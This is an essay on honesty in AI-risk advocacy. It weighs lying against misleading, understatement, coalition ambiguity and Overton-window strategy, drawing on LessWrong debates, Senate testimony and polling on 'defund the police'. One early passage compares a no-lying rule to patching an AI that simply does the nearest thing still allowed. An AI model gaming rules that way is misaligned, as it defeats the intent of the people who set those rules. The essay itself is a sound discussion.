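The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what lying is from the question of whether it is worse than other deception. In her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, Jennifer Saul argues that misleading someone is not generally better than lying to them. In one of her examples, a man who wants to kill a woman with a severe peanut allergy cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in it, he truthfully says no, but nobody would think better of him for avoiding a lie.

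People who do see a moral difference usually say that a misled listener shares the responsibility, because the listener drew a conclusion that the speaker never stated and that the listener could have asked about. This is a fair defence when the listener knows the subject, but a bad one when an adviser is talking to a legislator who has never heard that AI might escape human control and so has no reason to ask.

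A rule against literal lies also gives listeners little protection, because a speaker who can't say anything false can usually find something true that has the same effect. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a LessWrong post, compares the rule to fixing a badly designed AI by forbidding one kind of bad behaviour, when the AI will just do the nearest thing that is still allowed. The post also points out that people always choose what to say partly for its effect. For example, they share flattering truths more readily than embarrassing secrets. If so, choosing what to say can't be wrong in itself, and critics have to explain which omissions are wrong.

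One LessWrong user pressed this point against *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. The user takes an iron supplement once a week and doesn't mention it, so most people have a false belief about the user's diet. Honest people don't have to correct every such belief. The user suggested borrowing from the philosopher of language Paul Grice, who observed that listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation calls for. Nobody expects to hear about iron supplements, but a legislator who asks an AI expert what the dangers are will assume that the answer includes the worst one.

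While helping to evaluate a grant, Eli Tyre, another LessWrong user, talked to a number of people in AI policy who were connected with EA or worried about existential risk. He thought many of them argued for regulation by saying that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. He guessed that they were more worried about an AI takeover and had chosen the danger that was easier to defend. He did not call this lying, since they did believe in the biological danger and people in politics leave many things unsaid. But he found it disturbing that officials who might be able to act were getting advice from people who would not tell them how soon they expected the world to change.

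An official in this position misunderstands what the adviser believes, even though the official is right about biological weapons. That mistake can affect policy, because a law that stops chatbots from explaining how to grow a virus may do nothing to prevent a takeover. Tyre stressed that he was far from the work, and that some of the people he had in mind would say they did not know which risk was greater.

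Olivia Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and later moved to Washington, noticed that tone can mislead too. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, her dialogue with Habryka about the essay, she described the usual message, that AI has immense potential and immense risks and that governments should balance innovation with safety. She said this "doesn't sound like someone who thinks we all might die", though she did not call it a lie.

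She was more forgiving of leaving things out when time was short. An AI takeover takes a long time to explain, and she was often tempted to mention it briefly and move on to something true that was closer to the policy being discussed. She leaned towards thinking it acceptable not to raise existential risk in a meeting if the other person had too much to catch up on. But she disliked hearing people say there was "some chance of catastrophe" when they thought catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely. She also did not want people with milder views to exaggerate.

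Jimenez also disliked people asking others to keep quiet. A few people working on AI governance had told her they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked how they knew each other, and they wanted her to do the same. An honest answer from her would then have looked like a betrayal. Keeping your own opinions private is much easier to defend than asking a friend to help you hide them.

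### What happens when somebody asks?

Tyre thought policy advisers could leave their greatest fear unmentioned, but that they would be lying if someone asked them directly and they implied the risk was lower than they believed. People often defend reticence by saying that the reticent person would be honest if asked. Tyre suspected that many would not be, though he admitted he had no specific evidence.

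Habryka gave an example from a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters asked about the risk from AGI, including "various catastrophic projections", and how much it mattered in the near future. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, a think tank, answered "I don't know", then recommended independent tests of AI systems and better tracking of computing power. Habryka thought this did not accurately summarise what Matheny believed. He found it worrying because Matheny had a reputation in the field for being unusually open.

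Other users watched the recording and disagreed. One thought the senator's question had drifted towards how fast AI was advancing, so Matheny could have been admitting uncertainty about timing. Another noted that two witnesses had just played down apocalyptic risks and that Matheny let their answers stand, which this user called hiding rather than lying. Tyre himself was unsure. Nobody in the discussion cited a statement from Matheny about what he believed, so the example depends on Habryka's knowledge of him.

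Sam Altman's testimony that May is better documented. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to AI's effect on jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist sitting beside him, told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told them what his worst fear was. When asked again, Altman said he feared causing significant harm to the world. A commenter replying to Leahy and Alfour called this a lie of omission. Altman's view could have changed since he wrote the statement Blumenthal cited, but two weeks after the hearing he signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

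Altman is a company executive, not an EA leader, but his case shows that a truthful answer sometimes has to include a correction. Blumenthal offered a milder reading of Altman's words, and Altman went along with it.

### The case for keeping secrets

Leahy and Alfour said people should be honest even if they think honesty makes doom more likely. They presented this as a moral rule that holds whatever the consequences, though most of their reasons were about consequences. They said that people who conceal their views hurt allies they didn't know they had, that others copy what leaders and funders do, and that concealment spreads once a community rewards it.

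Many effective altruists are sympathetic to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results. A consequentialist can't rule out deception in advance. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that it may be right to do something in secret, or recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to recommend it openly. He reasoned that the results might be bad if everyone followed the advice or knew that others were following it. He also thought that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret.

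Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences from which British colonial governors managed people they did not consult. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in a 2010 article, *Secrecy in Consequentialism*. They argued that some acts are right only if virtually nobody finds out about them, and that we can accept this while still disapproving of such acts in public. Singer's work on poverty helped inspire EA, but the article is about moral theory and gives no advice on how to discuss AI.

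Someone who applied Sidgwick's argument to AI would say that a better chance of survival justifies softening a few statements. For this to work, they would have to be right about the danger, right that softer words will reduce it, and able to keep the softening secret. Secrecy is hard in a movement whose members argue about its messaging on public forums. The argument also gives everyone else a reason to distrust consequentialists who say they are being candid.

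Habryka's biggest complaint was that people working on AI governance had urged others to say less about existential risk in public. His next, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, was that a group caught hiding its members' connections finds it extremely hard to persuade people that it has stopped. He feared that officials would one day notice a close-knit group with a shared ideology and a lot of power in government, and try to destroy it because they could not tell who belonged. He thought effective altruists had lost their "conspiracy license" after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX, because the public now had good reason to want to know who was connected with whom.

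He thought secrecy was sometimes justified. He would help friends hide from an authoritarian government, or keep quiet about someone's being gay where people would punish them for it. But he thought secrecy required serious grounds for expecting people to do something quite unreasonable if they learned the truth, and that it was not enough to have considered their suspicions and found them false. A congressional aide briefly losing respect for you would hardly qualify as such a reaction.

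In the discussion of another LessWrong post, *A Dissent on Honesty*, someone proposed that people should aim for the "optimal" amount of truth-telling, which might be higher or lower than the average person's. Another person replied that people who want to spread the truth about AI risk, and to correct one another's mistakes, have obvious reasons to lie less than average. This argument is also consequentialist, and it is strongest for people whose influence depends mainly on others believing their warnings.

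### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a statement.

A speaker who says something they don't believe, and means to deceive, is lying in the ordinary sense. An opening bid in a negotiation is different if both sides know that it is one. A union that asks for 10% and would settle for 6% deceives nobody, because the employer expects it. But a legislator who asks an expert for advice does not expect an opening bid, so giving one could mislead them.

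**Does the audience end up with a false belief about the speaker's view?** The test covers only false beliefs about things the audience would expect to hear about, because otherwise every conversation would fail it.

One test is whether the speaker would answer truthfully if asked. A speaker who would dodge the question is hiding their view on purpose. But passing the test is not a full defence, because even a speaker who would answer truthfully may be misleading people who don't know enough to ask.

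**Would the plan survive being published?** Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for politics: a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can't be made public. Some honest plans also fail this test. The union can't announce that it would settle for 6%, because the employer would then offer less. The reason publication would ruin a plan therefore matters, since a legislator who learned that an adviser had been managing him would object to the deception itself.

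The table applies the tests to the researcher who wants a ban on superintelligence and has half an hour with a legislator.

| What she does | Does she believe what she says? | Does he understand her view? | Would she answer truthfully if asked? | Could she publish the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Understating:** talks about fraud and bad medical advice, and saves the ban for later | Yes | No | Perhaps, but the plan gives her a reason to dodge | Not without telling him what she was hiding |
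| **Overstating:** demands an end to all machine learning research, which she does not want | No | No | Not without giving up the demand | No, because the demand loses its force once he knows she doesn't want it |
| **Plain statement:** says she expects extinction and asks for the ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second-best advocacy, openly:** asks for a reporting law and says she would prefer a ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
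| **Second-best advocacy, silently:** asks for a reporting law and doesn't mention a ban | Yes | Only if he doesn't take the law to be all she wants | Yes, if she is honest | Usually |

Overstating does worst. The researcher has to say that she wants something she doesn't, and a direct question would expose her.

The main problem with understating is what the legislator believes afterwards. She can correct this in one sentence, by telling him that she has larger worries that would take longer to explain. She might lose some credibility, but he could decide for himself whether to hear more, and she could spend the rest of the half-hour on the reporting law.

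Advocating a second-best policy without saying that you would prefer a stronger one is the hardest case to judge, and probably the most common. One commenter on the essay wrote that politics often involves "bidding for the compromise you think is feasible". Legislators know that lobbyists do this and discount what they hear. They are less likely to discount what a scientist or one of their own advisers tells them, so silence that would be harmless from a lobbyist can mislead them. The commenter thought AI risk might also differ from ordinary politics in how people would regard those who had compromised if things went wrong.

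A speaker can pass all four tests and still want to move the Overton window, as MIRI does. The tests do not measure whether plain speech persuades anyone or how well a company informs the public, which Bensinger tried to judge in 2026.

### Ambiguity for the sake of a coalition

Campaigns create a further difficulty because people with different beliefs sign the same statement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included people who feared extinction and people with quite different worries.

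The statement prompted a LessWrong post, *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*. In a motte-and-bailey, a debater makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has gone. The author supported moving the window a long way but understood why outsiders worried that they might agree to a simple statement and later find they had lent their names to a much larger programme. The author wanted anyone who proposed a simple statement to say what else they thought followed from it, and thought MIRI had mostly done so, for example by admitting that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres.

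The post quotes an older description of "hedge drift", in which a careful claim loses its qualifications as other people repeat it. A speaker may secretly want this, because they can "sit safe in the motte" while others spread the bolder version. Such a speaker believes every word they say but relies on an exaggeration they would have to disown if asked.

One commenter defended a mild version of the trick. They thought it "not obviously a bad idea" to use some ambiguity to hold together a broad coalition of people worried about AI. On television, they would mention together that a list of popular people oppose building superintelligence and that a rogue superintelligence might kill us all. They would not usually take up the audience's attention by explaining that some people on the list reject the second claim. But they thought it would probably be a mistake to say outright that everyone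 agreed.

Both claims in the broadcast are true, but viewers would still form a false belief about the people on the list. The viewers could fairly complain, and so could the people on the list, because the campaign uses their reputations to support an opinion they don't hold. Adding the words "some of them also fear" would take up very little of the viewers' attention, which the commenter said is scarce. The commenter published the idea on LessWrong, whose readers mostly followed AI risk closely. Telling the television audience about it would be a better test of whether it is honest.

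ControlAI had run into the same problem in 2023. During its campaign against responsible scaling policies, a truck circled Parliament Square in London showing a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. ControlAI used the back of the truck to attack responsible scaling as having no checks, limits or control. A LessWrong user who otherwise thought the video was decent advocacy worried that passers-by would assume Christiano agreed with the rest of the campaign. Christiano had helped develop the policies the campaign opposed.

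The campaign's website was also anonymous at first. After people on LessWrong asked who was behind it, the site named Andrea Miotti as director and disclosed that he also worked at Conjecture. One user thought that Leahy and Alfour should say whether they were connected with the campaign, since this would help readers understand their essay. Another replied that anonymous political speech has good uses, such as protecting people from unfair retaliation. That is true, but the defence was awkward because the campaign had close ties to a company whose founders were demanding openness from everybody else.

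The post also raised a practical objection to ambiguity. Governments would have to do several complicated things to survive the arrival of superintelligence, and a few dozen leaders would need to understand why. A coalition that agreed only on a sentence might win one vote and then fall apart over what to do next. Manheim similarly thinks artists' unions and copyright campaigners can work well with people who fear extinction, provided everyone knows the others have different motives.

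### Do people call a speaker sincere because they agree?

The reader who questioned Manheim imagined a supporter of "defund the police" saying that the police really do deserve to lose their funding, and that a milder slogan would misrepresent how strongly the supporter feels. Whether people hear this as frank or as a tactic will depend on whether they share the supporter's view. The reader disagreed with the slogan but thought the argument about sincerity would turn into an argument about policing.

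Manheim replied that some supporters meant the slogan literally, but that the movement's leaders had said openly that they chose shocking language to widen the debate. A speaker may, however, choose a phrase for its shock value and also mean it.

The replies to Leahy and Alfour suggest that people's judgments about sincerity don't depend only on whether they agree about AI. Tyre agreed with almost all of the essay but disputed its framing. Another user favoured an immediate halt but thought the accusation of lying fitted few people, because even very bright researchers were often just confused about whether alignment would work.

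Agreement about AI risk matters more when people decide which omissions are important. An adviser who talked only about biological weapons left out the most important fact if an AI takeover is likely, but only an eccentric opinion if it isn't.

One way round this is to ask what the listener would want to know. A senator who believed in the danger would want to hear that an adviser expected AI to kill everyone within ten years. So would a senator who thought the idea ridiculous, because it would help the senator decide how far to trust the adviser on everything else.

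## Can anyone predict how a statement will move the window?

In his April 2026 essay, Davidmanheim argues that window-shifting fails even if it is honest, because it depends on forecasts nobody can make. He sets the moral objection aside, though he wishes it were enough. He mainly criticizes understating, which he compares to redesigning a house a little now so that you can slide the window later.

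People who understate their views justify it by predicting how their statements will move the window. If those predictions are unreliable, the justification fails, even for someone who doesn't mind misleading people. Manheim compares the Overton window to the stock market, where prices move but most people can't make money by trading on grand stories about the economy.

### Reactions to reactions

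Manheim sorts the effects of a statement by how many rounds of reaction the speaker has to predict. Suppose the researcher who wants a ban on superintelligence decides to talk in public only about chatbot fraud.

The first-order effect is how people interpret her words. To predict it, she would need to know who will hear them, in what form, and what each audience will take them to mean. Manheim thinks confident forecasts of even this effect are often wrong.

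Second-order effects are people's reactions to those reactions. Her allies may change their opinion of her, her opponents may organise, and people who had no opinion may decide which side she is on. Opportunists may borrow her phrases for something else. To predict the outcome, she would need to know how each group will respond to the others, but they are making plans too and may change them once they notice hers. Manheim thinks strategists often plan as if no one will respond to what they do.

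An advocate with a third-order plan says something now that she doesn't really endorse, because she expects it to make a related claim easier to advance in two years. She would have to predict the whole sequence of events, including those that nobody in the argument controls. Manheim calls such plans "speculative political discourse fiction".

Opponents and journalists have so much influence over what a message means because most people hear it second-hand, from others who choose which of the researcher's words to repeat and what to put beside them. Anyone whose interests her message threatens has a reason to promote a different interpretation. For example, an AI company could quote her speeches on fraud as proof that experts mainly worry about fraud, and then say that the new reporting law has dealt with it.

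### A plan with five steps

Manheim gives no numbers, but a made-up example shows why long plans are fragile. Suppose the researcher's plan needs five things to happen:

1. Legislators take her warnings about fraud seriously.
2. They pass the reporting law.
3. The law makes the public more willing to regulate AI.
4. Opponents fail to persuade people that the law has solved the problem.
5. She asks for the ban while there is still time for it to matter.

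If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of going as planned, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. She would then fail about five times out of six, even if she were right to feel fairly confident about each step.

The result depends heavily on the 70%, which is arbitrary. At 90% a step, the plan works about 59% of the time, and at 50% it works about 3% of the time. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. If they all depended on one thing, such as which party wins the next election, they could succeed or fail together, which would give the whole plan a 70% chance. But passing the law might provoke the opposition that defeats step four.

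The sum also treats the plan as all or nothing. The reporting law might be worth having even if the ban never comes, and the researcher could change course after a bad year. But a failed plan could leave her worse off than if she had never tried it.

Manheim objects that an advocate doesn't know whether her chance of preventing a catastrophe is 17%, 3% or 59%, so she can't use it to justify misleading anyone. If she knew it was 17% and every alternative had a 5% chance, it might be well worth taking.

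### Why do people think they can do it?

Manheim blames selection bias. Once most Americans supported gay marriage, or had turned against the Iraq War, it was easy to tell a neat story about how opinion had moved. Many stories about events that never happened would have sounded just as plausible beforehand. The few strategies that appear to have worked become teaching examples, but "nobody writes the postmortem on the strategic frame that vanished without effect".

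The Mackinac Center's account of school reform in Michigan is a teaching example that describes a success. There is no matching list of ideas that think tanks promoted for twenty years without result, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

Manheim thinks clever, politically engaged people are especially likely to be fooled. A policy expert might see an essay circulate among a small group in Washington and conclude that they understand public opinion, though the people sharing it are nothing like the public. A reader on the EA Forum suggested that people who are good at programming and similar work expect society to be as orderly as that work. That may be true of some people in EA, but the reader gave no evidence for it.

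Another reader noticed that conspiracy theorists tend to think their own side can't manipulate opinion while the other side does it all the time. Manheim agreed and suggested that selection bias also explains this, because people see their own failures firsthand but hear mostly about their opponents' most successful plots.

The argument shows that famous successes are poor evidence that window-shifting works, but not that it rarely works. Manheim says failures are "far more common", but he can't count them if nobody records them. He also chose his examples because they failed. One is animal rights activists' decades-long effort to make eating meat unacceptable, with tactics ranging from billboards to violence.

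### EA's messaging before 2023

Manheim's main example is EA's own caution about AI risk. After many people in the movement had spent years softening their message, the public became intensely interested in AI almost overnight, and prominent people outside EA began to talk about extinction without any of the preparation that EAs had thought necessary. He credits new technology for this change rather than the careful framing. He thinks the years of caution failed to move the window, widened the gap between the movement's public statements and its members' beliefs, and left it less ready to make its case when people wanted to hear it.

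He also describes how a movement can mislead itself. Newcomers learn the cautious version of its opinion because that is the public one, and people share the original only in private. Those waiting for a better moment to speak up can always decide that it hasn't arrived yet, until nobody remembers when they were supposed to do so.

Manheim qualifies this account in two ways. He says it exaggerates how convinced people in EA were, so some of what looked like caution was honest doubt. He also says that most of the credibility-building seems to have helped, and that some of the patient framing may have helped in ways he can't trace.

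The second qualification weakens his case considerably, because winning over machine-learning researchers before making stronger claims was part of the strategy he is criticising. If it helped, the strategy partly worked. ChatGPT's release explains why the public suddenly became interested in AI, but not why respected people were ready to say that AI could cause extinction. Years of quiet persuasion may or may not have contributed to that.

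Manheim agrees with Bensinger's verdict on EA's "eleven-dimensional chess", but admits that it is the kind of after-the-fact explanation he condemns. His own account of the history has the same fault, and he calls the pattern only "suggestive". For stronger evidence, he would need to compare EA with a similar movement that spoke bluntly throughout the same years.

### Testing the "defund the police" example

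Manheim's other long example is "defund the police", the slogan that spread in the US after police in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd in 2020. In his account, activists made an extreme demand so that milder reforms, such as moving some police money to social services, would look centrist. Republicans then tied the slogan to every Democratic candidate, and moderate Democrats spent two years disowning a position that most of them had never held. The milder reforms became less popular because people associated them with the slogan.

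He has little evidence that activists planned it this way. When a reader questioned the example, he quoted an article in which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called "defund" an "excellent choice" for people trying to start a national conversation, which words like "reallocate" had not done. She was praising the word for getting attention. In the passage he quoted, the article's writer, not Ocasio-Cortez, said that shocking language can shift the Overton window. According to EBSCO's reference article on the movement, some activists wanted to abolish the existing system of policing, so for them the slogan was not an exaggeration and may have been an understatement.

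Manheim is right that most Americans disliked the slogan. Karson (2020), in *64% of Americans oppose 'defund the police' movement, key goals*, reported a June 2020 ABC News/Ipsos poll in which 34% supported the movement. Fortune (2020) reported in July that Joe Biden and Donald Trump both opposed it, which fits Manheim's account of Democrats distancing themselves.

But he also says that polls consistently found the slogan unpopular among Black voters. The ABC News/Ipsos poll found the opposite, with 57% of Black Americans supporting the movement, according to the Miami Herald. The pollsters questioned only 686 people, so the figure for any one group is rough. Political scientists writing for Good Authority described the 2020 protests to people in several ways. Democrats, Republicans and independents all liked the protests less when the researchers described them as being about defunding the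 police, but majorities of Black respondents supported them under every description.

It is harder to tell whether the slogan damaged the policy behind it. Morning Consult's *Movement to ‘Defund The Police’ Isn’t Popular* (2020) supports Manheim. Most voters in its poll opposed the movement, but voters overall favoured moving police money to community development by 43% to 42%. In the ABC News/Ipsos poll, 60% opposed moving the money, almost as many as opposed the slogan. National Review pointed out that the question in that poll said the change could mean fewer police officers, which may explain the difference. Another poll, in ABC News' *63% support Black Lives Matter as recognition of discrimination jumps*, found that 55% opposed cutting police funding to pay for social services, though 63% supported the wider movement for racial justice.

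Vaughn, Peyton and Huber (2022), in *Mass support for proposals to reshape policing*, concluded from surveys and experiments that people opposed both the slogan of defunding the police and the policy itself. People disliked having fewer officers and having police do less of their traditional work. The slogan was supposed to help a moderate reform, moving money away from the police. If people disliked that reform whatever it was called, a gentler slogan might not have won enough support for it.

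Other reforms stayed popular. AP-NORC's *Widespread Desire for Policing and Criminal Justice Reform* (2020) found strong support among all races in June for body cameras and for holding police accountable for excessive force. In October, 66% of the people in Vaughn and colleagues' main survey supported efforts to reform the police, while 34% supported defunding and 23% supported abolition. These polls don't show whether support for reform would have been higher without the slogan, or whether politicians dropped reforms that voters liked.

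Whether the slogan seems to have worked also depends on when you look. In the summer of 2020, officials in cities around the country supported cutting or redirecting police budgets, and the slogan could have seemed a great success. Within months, some of them were calling for more policing as violent crime rose, and many cities later reversed their cuts or increased police funding. Anyone who blames the slogan for this reversal has to separate its effect from that of rising crime.

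The example is also poor evidence that nobody can predict how people will respond to a message. Within weeks of the slogan becoming famous, pollsters found that it was unpopular, and activists could have paid for a similar poll before adopting it. Activists who were overstating their demands on purpose could reply that they expected people to dislike the slogan and were counting on it to make smaller demands look reasonable by contrast. That effect is much harder to predict than the slogan's unpopularity, although researchers have tested it in experiments with other radical demands.

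### When can people plan ahead?

In a footnote, Davidmanheim grants that presenting ideas in stages sometimes works. Lawyers plan the order in which they bring cases and arguments, and some claims make no sense to an audience until it has learned the background. He thinks successful plans tend to have a well-defined audience, a short chain of causes, an institution behind them, and quick feedback that lets people correct mistakes. Someone trying to steer the whole public through essays and interviews has almost none of these advantages.

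This concession is important, though it appears in a footnote, because much of the caution that critics attribute to EA was aimed at machine-learning researchers, congressional staff or ministers, not the general public. An adviser who briefs the same ten officials every month, perhaps with a large funder's support, knows who they are and can see how they react. Manheim says he is unsure how far his advice applies to legislative negotiations, diplomacy and professionally run campaigns. His argument is therefore much stronger against a forum user with a theory about public opinion in 2028 than against a lobbyist.

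Quick feedback covers only part of a lobbyist's plan, though. The adviser soon learns whether an official will support a reporting law. But the justification for the understatement was that the law would make a ban on superintelligence easier to pass, and the adviser might wait years to learn whether it did.

Planning in stages doesn't require concealment either. One LessWrong commenter thought that policymakers understand the idea of moving the Overton window slowly, and usually go along with it if you admit you are doing it. The commenter's examples were the conservative legal movement and the campaign for renewable energy. Someone who works openly in stages is practicing second-best advocacy, and can find out early whether officials object to the eventual goal.

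### Isn't all good communication strategic?

The LessWrong reader who questioned Manheim's testimony also pointed out that vivid phrases are strategic in a harmless way. The reader gave the example of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes modern AI systems as grown and not crafted, because engineers train them without designing their inner workings. A technical explanation would be at least as accurate, but fewer people would understand it.

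Manheim was criticising attempts to use an audience's reaction to one claim to make another acceptable, not phrases like this. The distinction is clear in principle, but it depends on the speaker's purpose, which outsiders often can't see, and a single sentence may serve both purposes.

Manheim said he did not care about exact lines and was not laying down rules. The reader responded by comparing the problem to speeding. Driving at 61 mph in a 60 zone is harmless and driving at 200 might deserve prison, but reasonable people disagree about the speeds in between. The reader thought most disputes about strategic speech were in that middle range, and that people should not treat them as rule violations. Manheim largely agrees on that last point, since he writes in his essay that his argument gives nobody a licence to censure others for how they speak.

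The lack of a dividing line is a serious problem for anyone who wants to accuse someone else, but a smaller one for people checking their own conduct. Speakers can ask themselves whether they would still make a statement if its only effect were to help the listener understand that claim. The person who used the phrase about growing AI could easily say yes, but the researcher who talks about fraud to prepare the way for a ban probably could not.

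### Alexander's permission to disagree

Manheim also applies his argument to Scott Alexander, who had written that he partly disagreed with how some people communicated about AI risk and wanted to "give other people social permission to disagree too". Manheim approves of the disagreement, because he thinks EA has suffered from a false appearance of consensus. But he objects to Alexander dissenting in order to make others feel free to dissent, because that was an attempt to widen the window and so relied on a second-order effect.

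This is the least convincing part of Manheim's essay. Alexander believed what he said and announced why he was saying it, so nobody was misled. His forecast was also modest. He needed only a few readers who already agreed with him to find it easier to say so, and he could expect to see within days whether they did. Manheim is also trying to change how other people talk. He wants people in EA to "fight back against the false consensus", which they can hardly do without hoping that others will join them.

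His criticism makes more sense as a warning about priorities. Someone who mainly wants to change what others feel free to say may start choosing opinions for their effect. Manheim gives no sign that Alexander had done this.

### Does the argument count against plain statement too?

The argument that nobody can predict what a careful message will do applies to blunt messages too. Alexander believes that MIRI's early warnings drew investors to AI by convincing them that it would be powerful. Bensinger denies this, but if Alexander is right, MIRI's plain statements backfired in a way it did not foresee. Manheim admits that true statements do not always persuade people, and that people have ignored many of them for decades.

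He answers that a plain speaker doesn't rely on a hidden chain of causes. People can examine the claim, produce evidence against it and say where they disagree. The speaker learns which objections keep coming up, which parts of the argument are wrong, and who had agreed only out of loyalty. These benefits are also predictions, but the speaker can check them soon after speaking.

These benefits are to understanding, however, and a campaigner may care more about whether a law passes. Manheim says that strategic speech "usually underperforms just saying what is true". To support this claim, he would need to compare the results of the two approaches. He also argues that outcomes are unpredictable, which makes it harder for him to claim that plain speech has better ones.

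Unpredictability therefore favours plain speaking most strongly when people already have another reason to prefer it. If misleading a legislator is even slightly wrong, anyone who does it needs a good reason, and a forecast that might easily be wrong is a poor one. Someone who sees nothing wrong with misleading the legislator has no such reason to be candid, and might as well choose whichever approach is easier.

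Manheim suggests that people who would rather not give their opinion should say that they aren't going to talk about it.

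## Do bold demands help or hurt moderate ones?

Some predictions about the Overton window are easier to check than the long plans Manheim warns about. Researchers can show people an extreme proposal and then measure whether they like a moderate one more or less. Advocates who overstate their demands are betting that people will like the moderate proposal more. Stating a radical view plainly doesn't depend on that bet, but it may still help or hurt allies who are asking for less.

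Trevor Levin asked for this kind of evidence in 2024. His EA Forum profile, under the username tlevin, lists him as an AI governance program associate at Open Philanthropy who posts in a personal capacity. He helped decide which groups Open Philanthropy funded, so his opinion of what works in Washington carried more weight than most forum users' opinions.

### The ratchet and the poisoned well

In his post, tlevin complained that some people in AI safety policy relied too much on the image of a window. Nobody who tries to open a real window closes it by accident, so the image may make people forget that a radical proposal can backfire. He offered two other models.

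In the ratchet model, an advocate wins a small reform that does some good and is hard to reverse, so there is less to ask for next time. Levin's example was the American farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everybody and gets tens of billions of dollars in subsidies every year.

Levin's other model was "poisoning the well", in which a radical proposal can make its author look unreasonable, along with their allies and their other ideas. He thought this was a particular danger with policymakers, who have little time and judge proposals quickly by whether credible people agree on them.

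He pointed to the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a small win worth having. They authorized officials to collect information about the most advanced models, and a later government could expand that authority without creating it from scratch. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Executive orders are easy to reverse, so the example shows that a small win has to be hard to undo before anyone can build on it.

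### Replies from Washington

In one reply, a self-described longtime DC person wrote that Congress passes fewer bills than it used to, and that those it does pass tend to be sweeping laws such as Obamacare or huge packages that legislators feel they have to pass. The commenter thought this favoured big requests and couldn't think of an influential person in Washington who concentrated on small wins. But they also said that the huge packages include many small proposals, so they are a good way to get a modest request passed.

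Another commenter, Akash, had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers outside the AI safety world what annoyed them about meetings. None complained about people bringing overly radical ideas. The nearest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why something couldn't happen, for example because a particular committee had to approve it first. Akash concluded that advocates make policymakers less receptive by being uninformed or rude, or by wasting people's time. He had also found many policymakers curious about the most speculative-sounding scenarios, such as AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

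This is useful evidence, but it comes from people who agreed to talk to him. An official who thought AI safety advocates were cranks might have refused to meet any of them, or might have been too polite to say so. Levin was also partly worried about allies. A staffer can enjoy talking to a radical and still use the radical's proposal as a reason to ignore an ally's.

Levin answered that being radical and being uninformed are different faults, but that a more radical idea needs a better explanation. Radical proposals also tend to be harder to carry out. For example, officials can adjust an existing export-control law fairly easily, but a new agency to license large training runs would need extensive new administrative systems.

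Akash and Levin also disagreed about whether small wins would be enough. Akash thought this depended on how much had to change, since people who think voluntary standards would greatly reduce the risk will give more credit to the groups that secure them. Levin thought small wins could build up to drastic change if there was enough time. He accepted that if dangerous AI was only about three years away, it might be better to take a 2% chance of getting the policy one really wanted, but with five years he would still have started small.

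### The argument over Yudkowsky's TIME article

Levin and Akash disagreed most sharply about Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite moratorium and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

Akash listed the TIME article among the events that had moved the window in a strongly positive direction. His list also included the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google, and the one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Levin agreed about Hinton and the statement but was unsure about the letter, and he was surprised that anyone thought the TIME article had helped. He argued that warning people about a danger is very different from proposing that particular governments take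 drastic action.

He regularly heard people mention "bombing datacenters" as an example of an extreme idea. Sometimes this seemed to make a milder idea sound more reasonable, which is the effect that people who overstate their demands hope for. At other times, as he feared, people used it as evidence that the "doomers" wanted to do crazy things, and often that they were socially clumsy or didn't understand politics.

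When Levin posted the same complaint on the EA Forum, one user said that Yudkowsky's talk of "nuking data centres" had poisoned the well. Yudkowsky had not proposed using nuclear weapons on data centres. If someone on a forum full of people who worry about AI could misstate his proposal, a busy congressional aide could easily do so too.

Yudkowsky meant what he wrote in the article, but a reader who finds his demand alarming may react just as they would to a tactical one.

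Another EA Forum user suggested that bold speech could work by encouraging people who already agree to speak up, rather than by making other demands look moderate by comparison. People sometimes hide an opinion because they wrongly think hardly anyone shares it. If some lawmakers privately fear AI, one person who says so openly may make it easier for the others to do the same. This is an argument for stating one's real view, since exaggerating would encourage others to voice a view the speaker doesn't hold.

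### Do extremes make moderates look better?

The term "radical flank effect" comes from the sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), an online magazine about activism, he found that radical action increased support for the moderate groups. But it is hard to tell from donations whether radical action caused the increase. Radicals may turn to disruption because moderates are already attracting most of the attention and money.

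Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who hears about the radicals. In a 2017 paper that opens with a quote from the 2006 Daily Kos post, a political scientist tested the post's advice in six survey experiments on American policy debates. Adding an extreme policy to the options made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist and increased the share of people who preferred it.

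Respondents saw the moderate policy differently because they were comparing it with more extreme options, but those options did not appear to change what respondents themselves wanted. This only partly supports the tactical version of the Overton window. A legislator may find a reporting law more attractive next to a ban without becoming any more willing to consider the ban.

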